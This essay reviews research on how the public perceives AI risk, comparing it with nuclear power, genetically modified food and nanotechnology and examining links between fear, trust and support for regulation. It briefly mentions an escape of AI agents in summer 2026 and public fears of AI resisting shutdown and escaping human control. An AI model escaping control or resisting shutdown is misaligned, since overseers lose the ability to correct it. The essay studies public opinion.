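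Slovic found that the more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people considered it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. How unknown the risk seemed mattered less. Experts' judgments of risk followed annual deaths more closely. In an earlier ranking of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts put nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

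### Does more fear mean more demand for safety?

The policy finding is the main reason to care where AI falls on the map, but the 2013 study casts some doubt on it. In 1978, the riskier people considered an item, the safer they wanted it to become, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with 30 items. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average participants accepted them at their current level of risk.

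Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that this may be related to better scientific knowledge of the 30 risks, but they don't claim to have explained it. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. On average, participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer, but thought that smoking needed little or no change. Choice can't explain the difference, since smokers and skiers both choose their risk. The groups that had judged risks and benefits gave similar answers, so chance is also an unlikely explanation. Some answers may have been matched to the wrong activity, which would have destroyed a real correlation. The 2013 result is therefore a reason for caution about the policy finding, but not a strong reason to reject it.

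Even in the older studies, the finding compares hazards with each other. People wanted stricter rules for reactors than for bicycles. This doesn't imply that the people who dreaded reactors most wanted the strictest rules for them, although people often use the finding this way when they talk about AI.

### Where AI falls on the map

The most useful measurement of AI's position comes from *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 300 workers in Italy in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. Using scales from 1 to 7, participants rated the overall risk of seven digital hazards, then rated each hazard on five qualities related to dread and four related to unknown risk.

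| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and card details | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Identity theft | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Malware | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Generative AI | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the high-dread, high-unknown part of the map of perceived risks, where nuclear reactors used to be. The evidence for high unknown risk is stronger than the evidence for high dread. AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk, but it ranked fourth of seven for dread, close to phishing. Participants also rated its overall risk well below that of every crime on the list.

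AI seemed unfamiliar even to people who knew a lot about computers. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their ratings, and every group rated AI highest on unknown risk. This included the group most confident in its own cybersecurity skills, which considered the other threats well understood.

Averaging the American ratings from 2013 in the same way allows a rough comparison with older technologies. Nuclear power scores 5.6 for dread and 3.7 for unknown risk, motor vehicles 3.6 and 2.2, and X-rays 3.2 and 3.8. Generative AI, with 4.4 and 4.5, would fall between motor vehicles and nuclear power on dread. On unknown risk it would be level with food colouring, which had the highest average of the 30 American items.

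The two surveys took place in different countries 12 years apart, so small differences between their results mean nothing. On one question, the Americans rated whether a hazard kills many people at once, while the Italians rated whether few or many people are exposed to it. Someone who thinks chatbots are harmless could still say that many people are exposed to them, which would raise AI's dread score. The real difference in dread between AI and nuclear power may therefore be larger than the difference in their scores.

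The Italians also rated a fairly tame kind of AI. The survey defined it as technology that generates text, images and videos, and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples. Participants who feared that people would lose control of some future system had little reason to consider that fear when rating such products. This probably explains much of the contrast with the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which the question mentioned the danger to human survival and concern was widespread. The Italian survey also came more than a year before the warnings of September 2026.

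Larger surveys have covered AI, but they tell us less about its position:

- Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on all nine qualities. AI was one of them. But each of the 2,360 participants rated only 20, so about 47 people would have rated AI, and they did so before the launch of ChatGPT.
- Brauner and colleagues based their German survey on Slovic's work, but asked about risk and usefulness instead of qualities such as dread and newness.
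- WeLiveSecurity (2017) described a survey that listed AI among 15 hazards, including nuclear power, X-rays and car accidents. It asked only for an overall level of risk, which can rank hazards but can't place them on the map.

None of these surveys rated AI misuse, accidents and loss of control separately on the two dimensions. The method would allow it, because Slovic's list of 81 hazards had separate entries for reactor accidents, radioactive waste and nuclear war. There is no reason to give AI only one entry.

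The Italian ratings of online crime give some idea of where AI misuse might fall on the map. Participants considered phishing and identity theft very risky but well understood. Criminals can use AI for both, and if people think of an AI scam as just another scam, it should fall close to these crimes. An AI-assisted biological attack would surely arouse more dread, so misuse would probably be spread across much of the map. Accidents would be spread out too, since they range from a chatbot's wrong answer to a failed power grid.

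Loss of control would almost certainly score high on dread, partly because the score includes lack of control as one of its qualities. But people wouldn't necessarily consider it the greatest risk. In the German survey, people rated criminal misuse as a higher risk than loss of control, perhaps because they considered misuse much more likely.

### Would people fear AI less if they understood it better?

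Carbone and colleagues recommend communication that builds familiarity with AI and reduces uncertainty. This could well lower AI's score for unknown risk, but their data give little reason to expect that people would then see AI as less risky overall. Participants who felt more dread about AI tended to consider it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while unknown risk was almost unrelated to overall risk (−0.05).

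The American study from 2013 supports the same conclusion. With dread held constant, people considered less familiar hazards less risky. They thought food colouring and vaccinations were poorly understood but fairly safe, while they saw handguns and smoking as dangerous even though they felt they understood them well.

Nuclear power is the best example of how fear of a technology changes over time. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but it still ranked highest on dread. Its rating for killing many people at once had dropped by only about half a point, to 6.0 out of 7. The two studies were small and had different kinds of participants, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain. Still, people apparently got used to nuclear power without losing their dread of a disaster, and the same could happen with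 AI.

### How much do dread and unknown risk explain?

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, has long argued that the psychometric paradigm looks more successful than it is. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* sets out his objection that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He argues that the many replications don't strengthen the case for the model, because almost all the studies use the same misleading method.

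The main problem is that averaging people's risk ratings hides their disagreements. Suppose differences between hazards account for one fifth of the variation in individual ratings, and dread predicts those differences perfectly. Personal disagreement accounts for the other four fifths, so it is four times as large. Averaging the ratings of 76 people divides the variation from disagreement by 76, which leaves it about 0.05 times as large as the variation between hazards. Dread then accounts for 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the variation in the averages, although it predicts any one person's ratings no better than before.

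Real data show a similar gap between averages and individuals. In the 2013 study, which used averages, the nine qualities accounted for 82% of the variation in perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues also got 82% for their 1,004 averages, and their result is more impressive because they tested the predictions on hazards they had held back. But among individual Italians, a correlation of 0.47 means that dread accounted for only about 22% of the variation in how risky they considered AI. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the American studies looked at differences between hazards and the Italian one at differences between people, a distinction that is also the best reply to Sjöberg.

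Averages are suited to explaining why a country regulates reactors more strictly than bicycles, but not why one person fears AI more than her neighbour does. Personal disagreements largely cancel out in public opinion, as they do in averages. Fox-Glassman and Weber take roughly this position. They accept that averages hide differences between people and probably make individuals look more consistent than they are, but still see value in a broad view of many hazards.

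Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, including some recent concerns such as fake news on the internet. They analysed both the averages and the individual ratings. Dread and unknown risk appeared clearly in the averages but got only modest support in the individual ratings. Sjöberg was therefore right that averaging makes the structure look neater, although averaging alone doesn't produce it.

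Individual data also changed the finding on how a hazard's perceived risk relates to its perceived benefit. The studies from 1978 and 2013 found no significant link, but Sokolowska and Rey found a very strong negative one. Each of their participants rated both risks and benefits, whereas the 2013 study had different people rate each. The affect heuristic would produce such a negative link.

It is also uncertain whether there are exactly two dimensions. In the ratings of 1,004 hazards, one dimension was far more important than any other, and the second was only slightly more important than the third, fourth and fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge were at least as closely tied to the main dimension as to the second. Hussain and colleagues conclude that a division into dread and unknown risk may be too simple.

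*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, used American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For all four hazards, gut dread, fatal consequences and catastrophic impact formed one factor, and being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists formed another. For two of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third.

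Lack of control was associated mainly with unknown risk in 1978, but with dread by 2013. This complicates research on AI because control is central to one of its main dangers. A single dread score could combine a person's fear of mass death with the feeling that nobody can stop AI, and these may call for different measures. Surveys about AI should therefore report control separately from dread.

### What people feared and demanded before

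A position on the map doesn't tell us what people want done. Three earlier technologies led to very different demands.

| Technology | Main fears | Public demands |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents, radiation and waste; the link to nuclear weapons | Stricter regulation, a halt to new reactors, closures; limits on weapons |
| Genetically modified food | Tampering with nature; unknown effects on health and the environment | Labels and bans |
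| Nanotechnology | Few specific fears, because few people knew about it | Very few |

People feared nuclear power because of what could happen in a disastrous year, even though they expected few deaths from it in an ordinary one. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that members of the League of Women Voters gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of annual deaths among 30 activities and technologies, but still rated it the riskiest. Fear of AI is similar, since many people who get useful answers from a chatbot every day are also concerned that future systems could threaten human survival.

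The demands are similar too. In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. This is the same idea as pausing AI development until somebody has shown it is safe. Because the same science led to both reactors and bombs, people also wanted international agreements on weapons. AI likewise poses risks of both accidents and deliberate attacks, and the voters who rated the 18 scenarios also favoured international bodies or treaties.

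A ban on AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear reactors. Reactors are large, expensive and hard to hide, so a government that wants to close them knows where they are. It can find the data centres that train the largest AI models in a similar way, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it for download. Most people also never noticed whether their electricity came from a reactor, and it could come from elsewhere when new reactors were banned, whereas a ban on chatbots would take away a product that people choose to open.

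AI has also had no accident with the effect of Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979. That accident killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter rules and stronger opposition. Slovic thought this was because people took it as a signal. People learn little about future accidents from one in a familiar system, such as a train crash, but a small accident in a poorly understood system may be a warning of something much worse.

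By this reasoning, AI's high unknown risk matters even if it doesn't make AI seem riskier from day to day, because it could make people react more strongly when something goes wrong. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 seems a good candidate for such a signal, but the polls from that autumn can't show whether people took it as one.

Many people objected to genetically modified food for reasons that had little to do with accidents. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. Of those surveyed, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of these opponents wanted it prohibited however large the benefits and however small the risks. These "absolutists" felt more disgust than other respondents at the thought of eating such food.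 People who felt more disgust also tended to support legal restrictions more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for how people judged the risks and benefits.

If that is right, no safety test would have satisfied these opponents. But agreeing with an extreme statement in a survey is easy and doesn't prove that someone would hold to it. Royzman and colleagues (2020), in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, argue that most of this opposition comes from expected harm. A person who thinks genetically modified food is dangerous may not accept the premise when a survey asks her to imagine that it is safe.

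Some objections to AI also look like matters of principle. Better safeguards against accidents wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks generative AI is built on stolen work. Others object to machines that replace human company, even if they work perfectly. But the most common fears about AI concern consequences, such as false information, crime and lost jobs. Researchers could find out how many people object on principle by asking whether AI should be banned no matter how large its benefits and how small its risks. They would need to ask about particular uses, since someone may reject an AI judge on principle but accept an AI that finds tumours.

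The demand for labels on genetically modified food fits AI quite well, because people often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, just as they can't tell by looking whether a tomato has been modified. A label lets people who object avoid the product without a ban for everyone else. It would do nothing about loss of control, though, because people can't escape a runaway system by choosing not to use it.

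**Nanotechnology**, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few atoms, aroused little public fear, mostly because few people had heard of it. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) studied what happens when such people learn more. They gave a random half of their American participants a short, balanced description of possible risks and benefits, and gave the others almost no information.

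Among people who had not read a description of nanotechnology, worldview made little difference to their opinion of it. Reading the same description made people who valued individual freedom and accepted social hierarchy more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, and made those who favoured equality and collective responsibility less likely to think so. The experiment therefore counts against the hope that as people learn more about a technology, they will come to agree about it or like it.

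Most Americans have already followed news about AI's risks, so reading a few paragraphs is unlikely to give them their first opinion of AI as a whole. But people who know a lot about chatbots can still know nothing about how an AI system might resist being switched off. Many may be as unfamiliar with this danger as the public once was with nanotechnology. If so, their reaction could depend on who explains it and whether the explanation fits what they already think about companies and governments.

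### What daily use changes

None of the three earlier technologies gave people as much direct experience as AI does. Few people have operated a reactor. Most Americans have eaten genetically modified ingredients without noticing, and the benefits went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Millions of people talk to AI systems every day and can judge for themselves whether the answers are useful.

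Regular use made cars less frightening. A driver chooses to take the risk, feels in control and has made thousands of trips without an accident. But in the Rutgers University survey, people who use AI every day were about as worried as Americans in general. This suggests that using AI reduces worry only slightly, if at all, though daily users may differ from other people in ways that hide a larger effect.

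One reason may be that experience teaches people about only some of the dangers. Psychologists distinguish between hazards that people know from experience, such as bicycling, and those they know from descriptions, such as nuclear power (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*). AI belongs to both groups. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year will learn how often it makes things up, just as a cyclist learns which junctions are dangerous. But she won't learn whether a future system could escape human control. For that she depends on news reports, films and experts, as people did with nuclear power.

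Drivers feel in control of the risk they take, whereas people control only some of their exposure to AI. They can decide whether to open a chatbot, but not whether an employer uses AI to reject their application or a company trains a more powerful system. Having that choice may make the risks of using a chatbot seem acceptable, while the other risks remain as involuntary as those of living near a nuclear reactor.

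People who can't control a danger themselves may judge it by how much they trust whoever can. Pauer and colleagues asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands about 33 risks. Contrary to what they expected and what an influential study from 2000 had found, trust in the authorities didn't matter most to people who felt they knew little about a risk. Further analyses suggested that trust matters more to people who feel they have too little personal control. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses, and most of the participants were students, so this finding needs another test. If it holds for AI, a regulator people trust may do more to calm their fear of losing control than teaching them how the technology works.

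## Which fears go together with support for regulation?

People who see AI as dangerous are more likely to want governments to restrict it. Whether it matters which danger they have in mind is less clear. To find out, researchers need to ask the same people about several fears and several policies, and few have done so. The best clue comes from a German survey, in which people who feared that AI would become uncontrollable were much more likely to think that planned European rules were too weak.

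### Thirteen problems, all important

Some of the earliest detailed results come from *Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), who surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. The survey listed 13 problems that AI might cause, such as cyberattacks, biased hiring and unemployment. Each respondent saw five of these, chosen at random, and judged how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. Respondents also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each problem carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

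On average, people rated every problem between 2 and 3. Data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and false or harmful content online received the highest ratings. People thought the failure of a critical AI system that kills at least a tenth of humanity was one of the least likely problems. They also rated it as less important than an AI that goes against its users' values while doing its job, for example by physically harming someone. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated the larger disaster as less important because they considered it improbable. If so, the importance ratings combine how bad a problem would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone should act on it.

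The ratings depended more on the respondent than on the problem. About 85% of people over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of people under 38. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated all 13 problems lower than other people did. This suggests that people differ more in how much they worry about AI overall than in which dangers they want addressed. However, each rating combined fear with a view on policy, so the survey couldn't show how the two are related.

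### Perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI

Bullock and colleagues measured fears and policy views separately in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. People mostly rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

The perceived-risk score is a person's average rating of four statements. One is that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the others are that robots or AIs may harm the person answering, people in the United States, and future generations. None of the statements describes how the harm would happen, so the score doesn't separate misuse, accidents and loss of control. Someone who worries about AI scams and someone who worries about runaway machines could both score 6.

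Bullock and colleagues measured support for AI policy with two scores. The softer one covers slowing down AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The stronger one covers bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on the development of sentient AI. Average support was similar, at 4.8 for the softer score and 4.7 for the stronger one.

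There were also three scores for trust:

- Trust in government combines a direct question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
- Trust in AI companies covers whether people trust them, whether developers put safety before profit, and whether developers can control all current and future versions of their AI.
- Trust in the technology covers chatbots, large language models, robots and AI that plays games.

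The table shows how closely each score was related to support for the two kinds of policy, controlling for the other scores and for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
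| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

These coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. The 0.59 compares two people who are alike in everything the model holds constant, except that one has the average perceived-risk score of 4.56 and the other scores one standard deviation (1.62 points) higher, at 6.18. The model predicts that the second person's support for bans will be 0.59 standard deviations higher. One standard deviation of support for bans is 1.63 points, so the difference is about one point on the seven-point scale.

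Perceived risk is strongly related to support for regulation, for a survey of opinions. Age, gender and the other background characteristics accounted for only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

Perceived risk seems to matter more for support for bans than for support for slower development, but the wording of the statements could explain the difference. People who tend to agree with every statement would score higher on both perceived risk and support for bans, because agreeing always raises those scores. Their scores for slowing AI would rise less, because one of the three statements in that score opposes regulation.

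All three bans concern very advanced AI, so people who fear extinction might support them more than people who fear only personal harm. Averaging the four statements about risk hides any such difference.

### Does it matter which danger people fear?

A larger and more recent survey confirms the general link between perceived risk and support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw AI mainly as a risk agreed more strongly that it "requires regulation" than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale with other characteristics held constant. The difference between people with high and low levels of education was about as large, at 0.66 points.

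This survey can't separate the dangers either, because people placed AI on a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who expects both great benefits and great dangers would have to choose the middle, as would someone who expects neither.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, did put several kinds of danger into one model. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. People who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, explained why in their own words. The researchers grouped the coded answers into five themes:

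- lost jobs and less human contact at work
- loss of control, autonomy or freedom
- misuse, ethical concerns and inadequate regulation
- privacy, surveillance and false information
- uncertain effects on society, especially on education

They then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help predict which others. The themes accounted for almost none of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI. Even the misuse theme, which included complaints about inadequate regulation, didn't predict support.

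This doesn't rule out a link between the kind of danger people fear and their support for regulation. About 90% of people wanted legal requirements, so there were few opponents to compare them with. The themes are also a rough measure of fear, since someone who mentioned only jobs may have been just as worried about losing control of AI.

People were more divided about the rules the European Union was then planning. About 49% called them appropriate, 32% not strict enough and 11% too strict. On this question, fear of losing control did matter. Of the people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% said the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 14% of those who disagreed somewhat and 17% of those who disagreed strongly.

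The survey also asked whether AI would spread more false information. In the network, these answers were linked to views of the European rules only through the fear of uncontrollable AI. Wanting stricter rules therefore seems more closely tied to fear of losing control than to worry about false information. The survey had no similar rating for fear of criminals using AI, so we can't tell whether fear of misuse matters as much.

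Only about 23% of people had heard of the European rules. Most of the others still gave an opinion, probably reflecting a general wish for tougher or looser rules. Some people may also have taken "uncontrollable" to mean poorly regulated, and so would think the planned rules were too weak.

Cremaschi and colleagues report percentages in their tables that imply fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether people call the European rules too weak. But they attribute 87.7% of the variation in views of the rules to this fear, which makes it sound like a much better predictor of a person's views than it is.

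### Trust pulls in different directions

People may want regulation because they distrust whoever is in charge of AI, rather than because they fear a particular danger. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot of trust.

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, but only 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government may want strict rules without knowing who should write or enforce them.

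The coefficients that Bullock and colleagues found suggest that people who trust AI companies or the technology see less need to slow it down, while people who trust the government are more willing to let it step in. The evidence on trust in government is weaker than its coefficient implies, because its correlation with support for slowing AI was close to zero (−0.05) before any adjustment.

The coefficient for trust in government is positive because the model compares people with equal trust in companies and in the technology. People who trust the government also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50) and the technology (0.39), and both of these go with less support for slowing AI. In the model without perceived risk, the coefficient for trust in government is 0.23. The overlaps with trust in companies and with trust in the technology each reduce this by about 0.14, which leaves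 −0.05. So people who trust the government are no more likely than others to support a slowdown.

Whether people think the government can regulate AI may also matter more than whether they trust the government. When Bullock and colleagues dropped the two questions about the government's power and used only the direct question about trust, the coefficients in the full model fell from 0.16 and 0.12 to 0.08 for both policies.

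Trust and fear are also hard to separate. One question in the score for trust in companies is whether developers can control all current and future versions of their AI. A person who answers "no" is describing a possible loss of control, but the model counts this as distrust of companies rather than perceived risk, so it may understate how much fear of losing control matters.

Trust in AI companies may also reduce support for bans by leading people to see AI as less risky. People who trusted the companies were less likely to support bans (coefficient −0.11), but this link disappeared when the researchers added perceived risk to the model.

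Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American results, because Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all, not whether to slow or ban it. They also asked about confidence in government generally, not about its power to regulate AI. Someone can think AI requires regulation while doubting that their own government would regulate it well.

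In the United States, trust in government also depends on who is in power. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into a Republican presidency, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI. Bullock and colleagues used data from 2023, when a Democrat was president. The people who trust the government today are probably not the ones who trusted it then, and they may want different things from it.

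Support for regulation crosses these divides. In early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some people who trust the leaders of AI companies also want rules for those companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, and 24% had at least some trust in the leaders. At least 10% of adults, or about four in ten of those with some trust, must have been in both groups.

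### People who like AI also want rules

Fear of AI does not seem to be the main reason people support regulation. In a June 2026 poll by Johns Hopkins University, people who used AI often and viewed it favourably also wanted regulation. In August, Rutgers University found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 50% described themselves as worried about AI, so at least 9% wanted strict regulation without describing themselves as worried.

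An older study found that liking AI and wanting rules for it are largely separate. In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They asked respondents whether AI would benefit them personally and society as a whole, and whether they supported using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

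They also measured four general outlooks, which they called cultural values: individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and techno-skepticism. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference from society, and egalitarians want more equality between social groups. Techno-skeptics distrust new technology and the people who develop it.

People who expected AI to be beneficial were much more likely to support its use, but perceived benefit was a poor predictor of whether they wanted regulation. The full model accounted for 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. It accounted for 19% without the links from perceived benefit to policy views, but only 8% without the links from the four outlooks.

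O'Shaughnessy and colleagues didn't measure how risky people thought AI was, so the results don't show that fear of AI is unimportant. Their measure of techno-skepticism comes close to such a fear. One of its four statements, that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", resembles a fear of losing control but applies to all technology. Their measure of risk aversion is about life in general, and more risk-averse people tended to support AI more.

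People with higher incomes and people in cities expected more personal benefit from AI, supported its use more and were more likely to want it regulated. Older and more conservative people were more hesitant about using AI but less supportive of government regulation. The researchers also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a course on AI. The students' support for the use of AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, but their support for government regulation was almost identical.

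The age pattern has since changed, or at least depends on the question. In the 2023 American survey, older people were more supportive of slowing and banning AI, and in the 2025 seven-country survey they were more supportive of regulation.

AI enthusiasts may want rules because they expect to keep using AI and want it to be reliable, just as frequent flyers want airlines to follow safety rules. They may also see both large risks and large benefits. In the seven-country survey, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly supported regulation more than those who didn't, so support doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance of the technology.

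### Why fear may not be the cause

None of these studies shows that making people more afraid of AI would make them support regulation. One problem is that so many people already support it, which can limit the correlation between a fear and support. Suppose that 90% of a country wants AI regulated, half the country fears losing control of AI, and every opponent of regulation belongs to the unafraid half. Support would then be 100% among people with the fear and 80% among the rest. This is the strongest link possible with these numbers, but the correlation would be only 0.33, and the fear would account for 11% of the variation in support.

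A weak correlation can therefore mean that nearly everyone agrees, rather than that fear is unimportant. Researchers learn more from measures that divide people. Average support for the bans in the 2023 American survey was not far above the middle of the scale, which left more room for support to vary with people's fears.

A third factor, such as general distrust of powerful institutions, could also cause both the fear and the support. In the 2023 survey, perceived risk and support for bans had a correlation of 0.64 before any adjustment. If general distrust had a correlation of 0.8 with each of them, it would produce this figure (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) even if perceived risk and support had no effect on each other.

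Bullock and colleagues held three kinds of trust constant, which deals with part of this problem. But they could account only for the distrust they measured, and they did not ask directly whether people distrust scientists, billionaires or change in general.

Policy views could also shape fears. Someone may support a ban on advanced AI out of loyalty to a politician who calls for it, and only later come to think of AI as dangerous. Someone who already wants the government to keep large companies in check may find warnings about AI convincing because they support that view. People who answer questions about risks and policies in the same survey may also try to make their answers consistent.

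Complex statistical models don't establish whether fears shape policy views or the reverse. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that outlooks affect perceived benefit, which in turn affects policy views, and they acknowledge that models with different assumptions could fit the data equally well. Cremaschi and colleagues let the data determine many of the links in their network, but they ruled out some directions in advance. An arrow from fear of uncontrollable AI to views of the European rules is therefore not evidence that the fear came first. People who thought the rules were too weak were about twice as likely to have a strong fear of uncontrollable AI as those who thought them appropriate (60% compared with 29%), but we would expect this difference whichever came first.

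Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people several times. If people whose fear of losing control of AI grew in spring were more likely to start supporting a ban by autumn, the support would be less likely to have caused the fear. But a third factor, such as an alarming news story, could still have caused both, so researchers also run studies in which they randomly vary how they describe the danger.

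## Does describing the danger differently change what people support?

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly vary how they describe AI to find out whether the description changes people's answers. A survey before and after an event can't show this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after a discussion of existential risk. People who go to such a talk aren't typical of the public, and some may change their answers to agree with the speaker.

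Experiments so far suggest that reading about AI's dangers makes people clearly more worried but only slightly more supportive of regulation. Researchers know much less about whether these effects depend on which danger people read about.

Campaigners and researchers often fail to distinguish four outcomes. Worry is how dangerous people think AI is. Policy support is whether they favour a measure when asked about it. Salience is how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, and willingness to act is whether they would sign a petition or contact a politician. Someone can be very worried about AI and favour a ban on it, yet vote based on petrol prices and never contact a politician.

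### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

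One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

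| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

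The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. There was no consistent sign that they made people less concerned about present harms. Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it didn't recur in June. The June result is consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

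If anything, concern about catastrophe spread to present harms, since both clearly increased in the first experiment. This would fit a general unease about AI. But in Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, catastrophic and present risks formed separate factors, so people's ratings of the two didn't simply reflect one attitude.

Participants in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whether or not they had read about catastrophe. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is hard to justify if catastrophe means human extinction. Some may have answered quickly, as people in the German survey seem to have.

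Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, whether they supported AI policies, but their article gives no results for either. It therefore provides good evidence that catastrophe headlines increase one kind of worry, but no evidence that they increase support for regulation.

### From worry to support for regulation

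An American experiment from May 2024 did report effects on support for regulation. All 3,165 participants read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. A third group instead read an article of similar length about risks in the same areas, including serious errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write.

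On seven-point scales, the article about risks worsened people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI by 0.31 points. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points but didn't clearly reduce support for regulation.

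These figures may be a little off because the researchers tried to screen out careless participants by removing people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, and it ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two groups. The remaining article readers were therefore probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may have different views on regulation.

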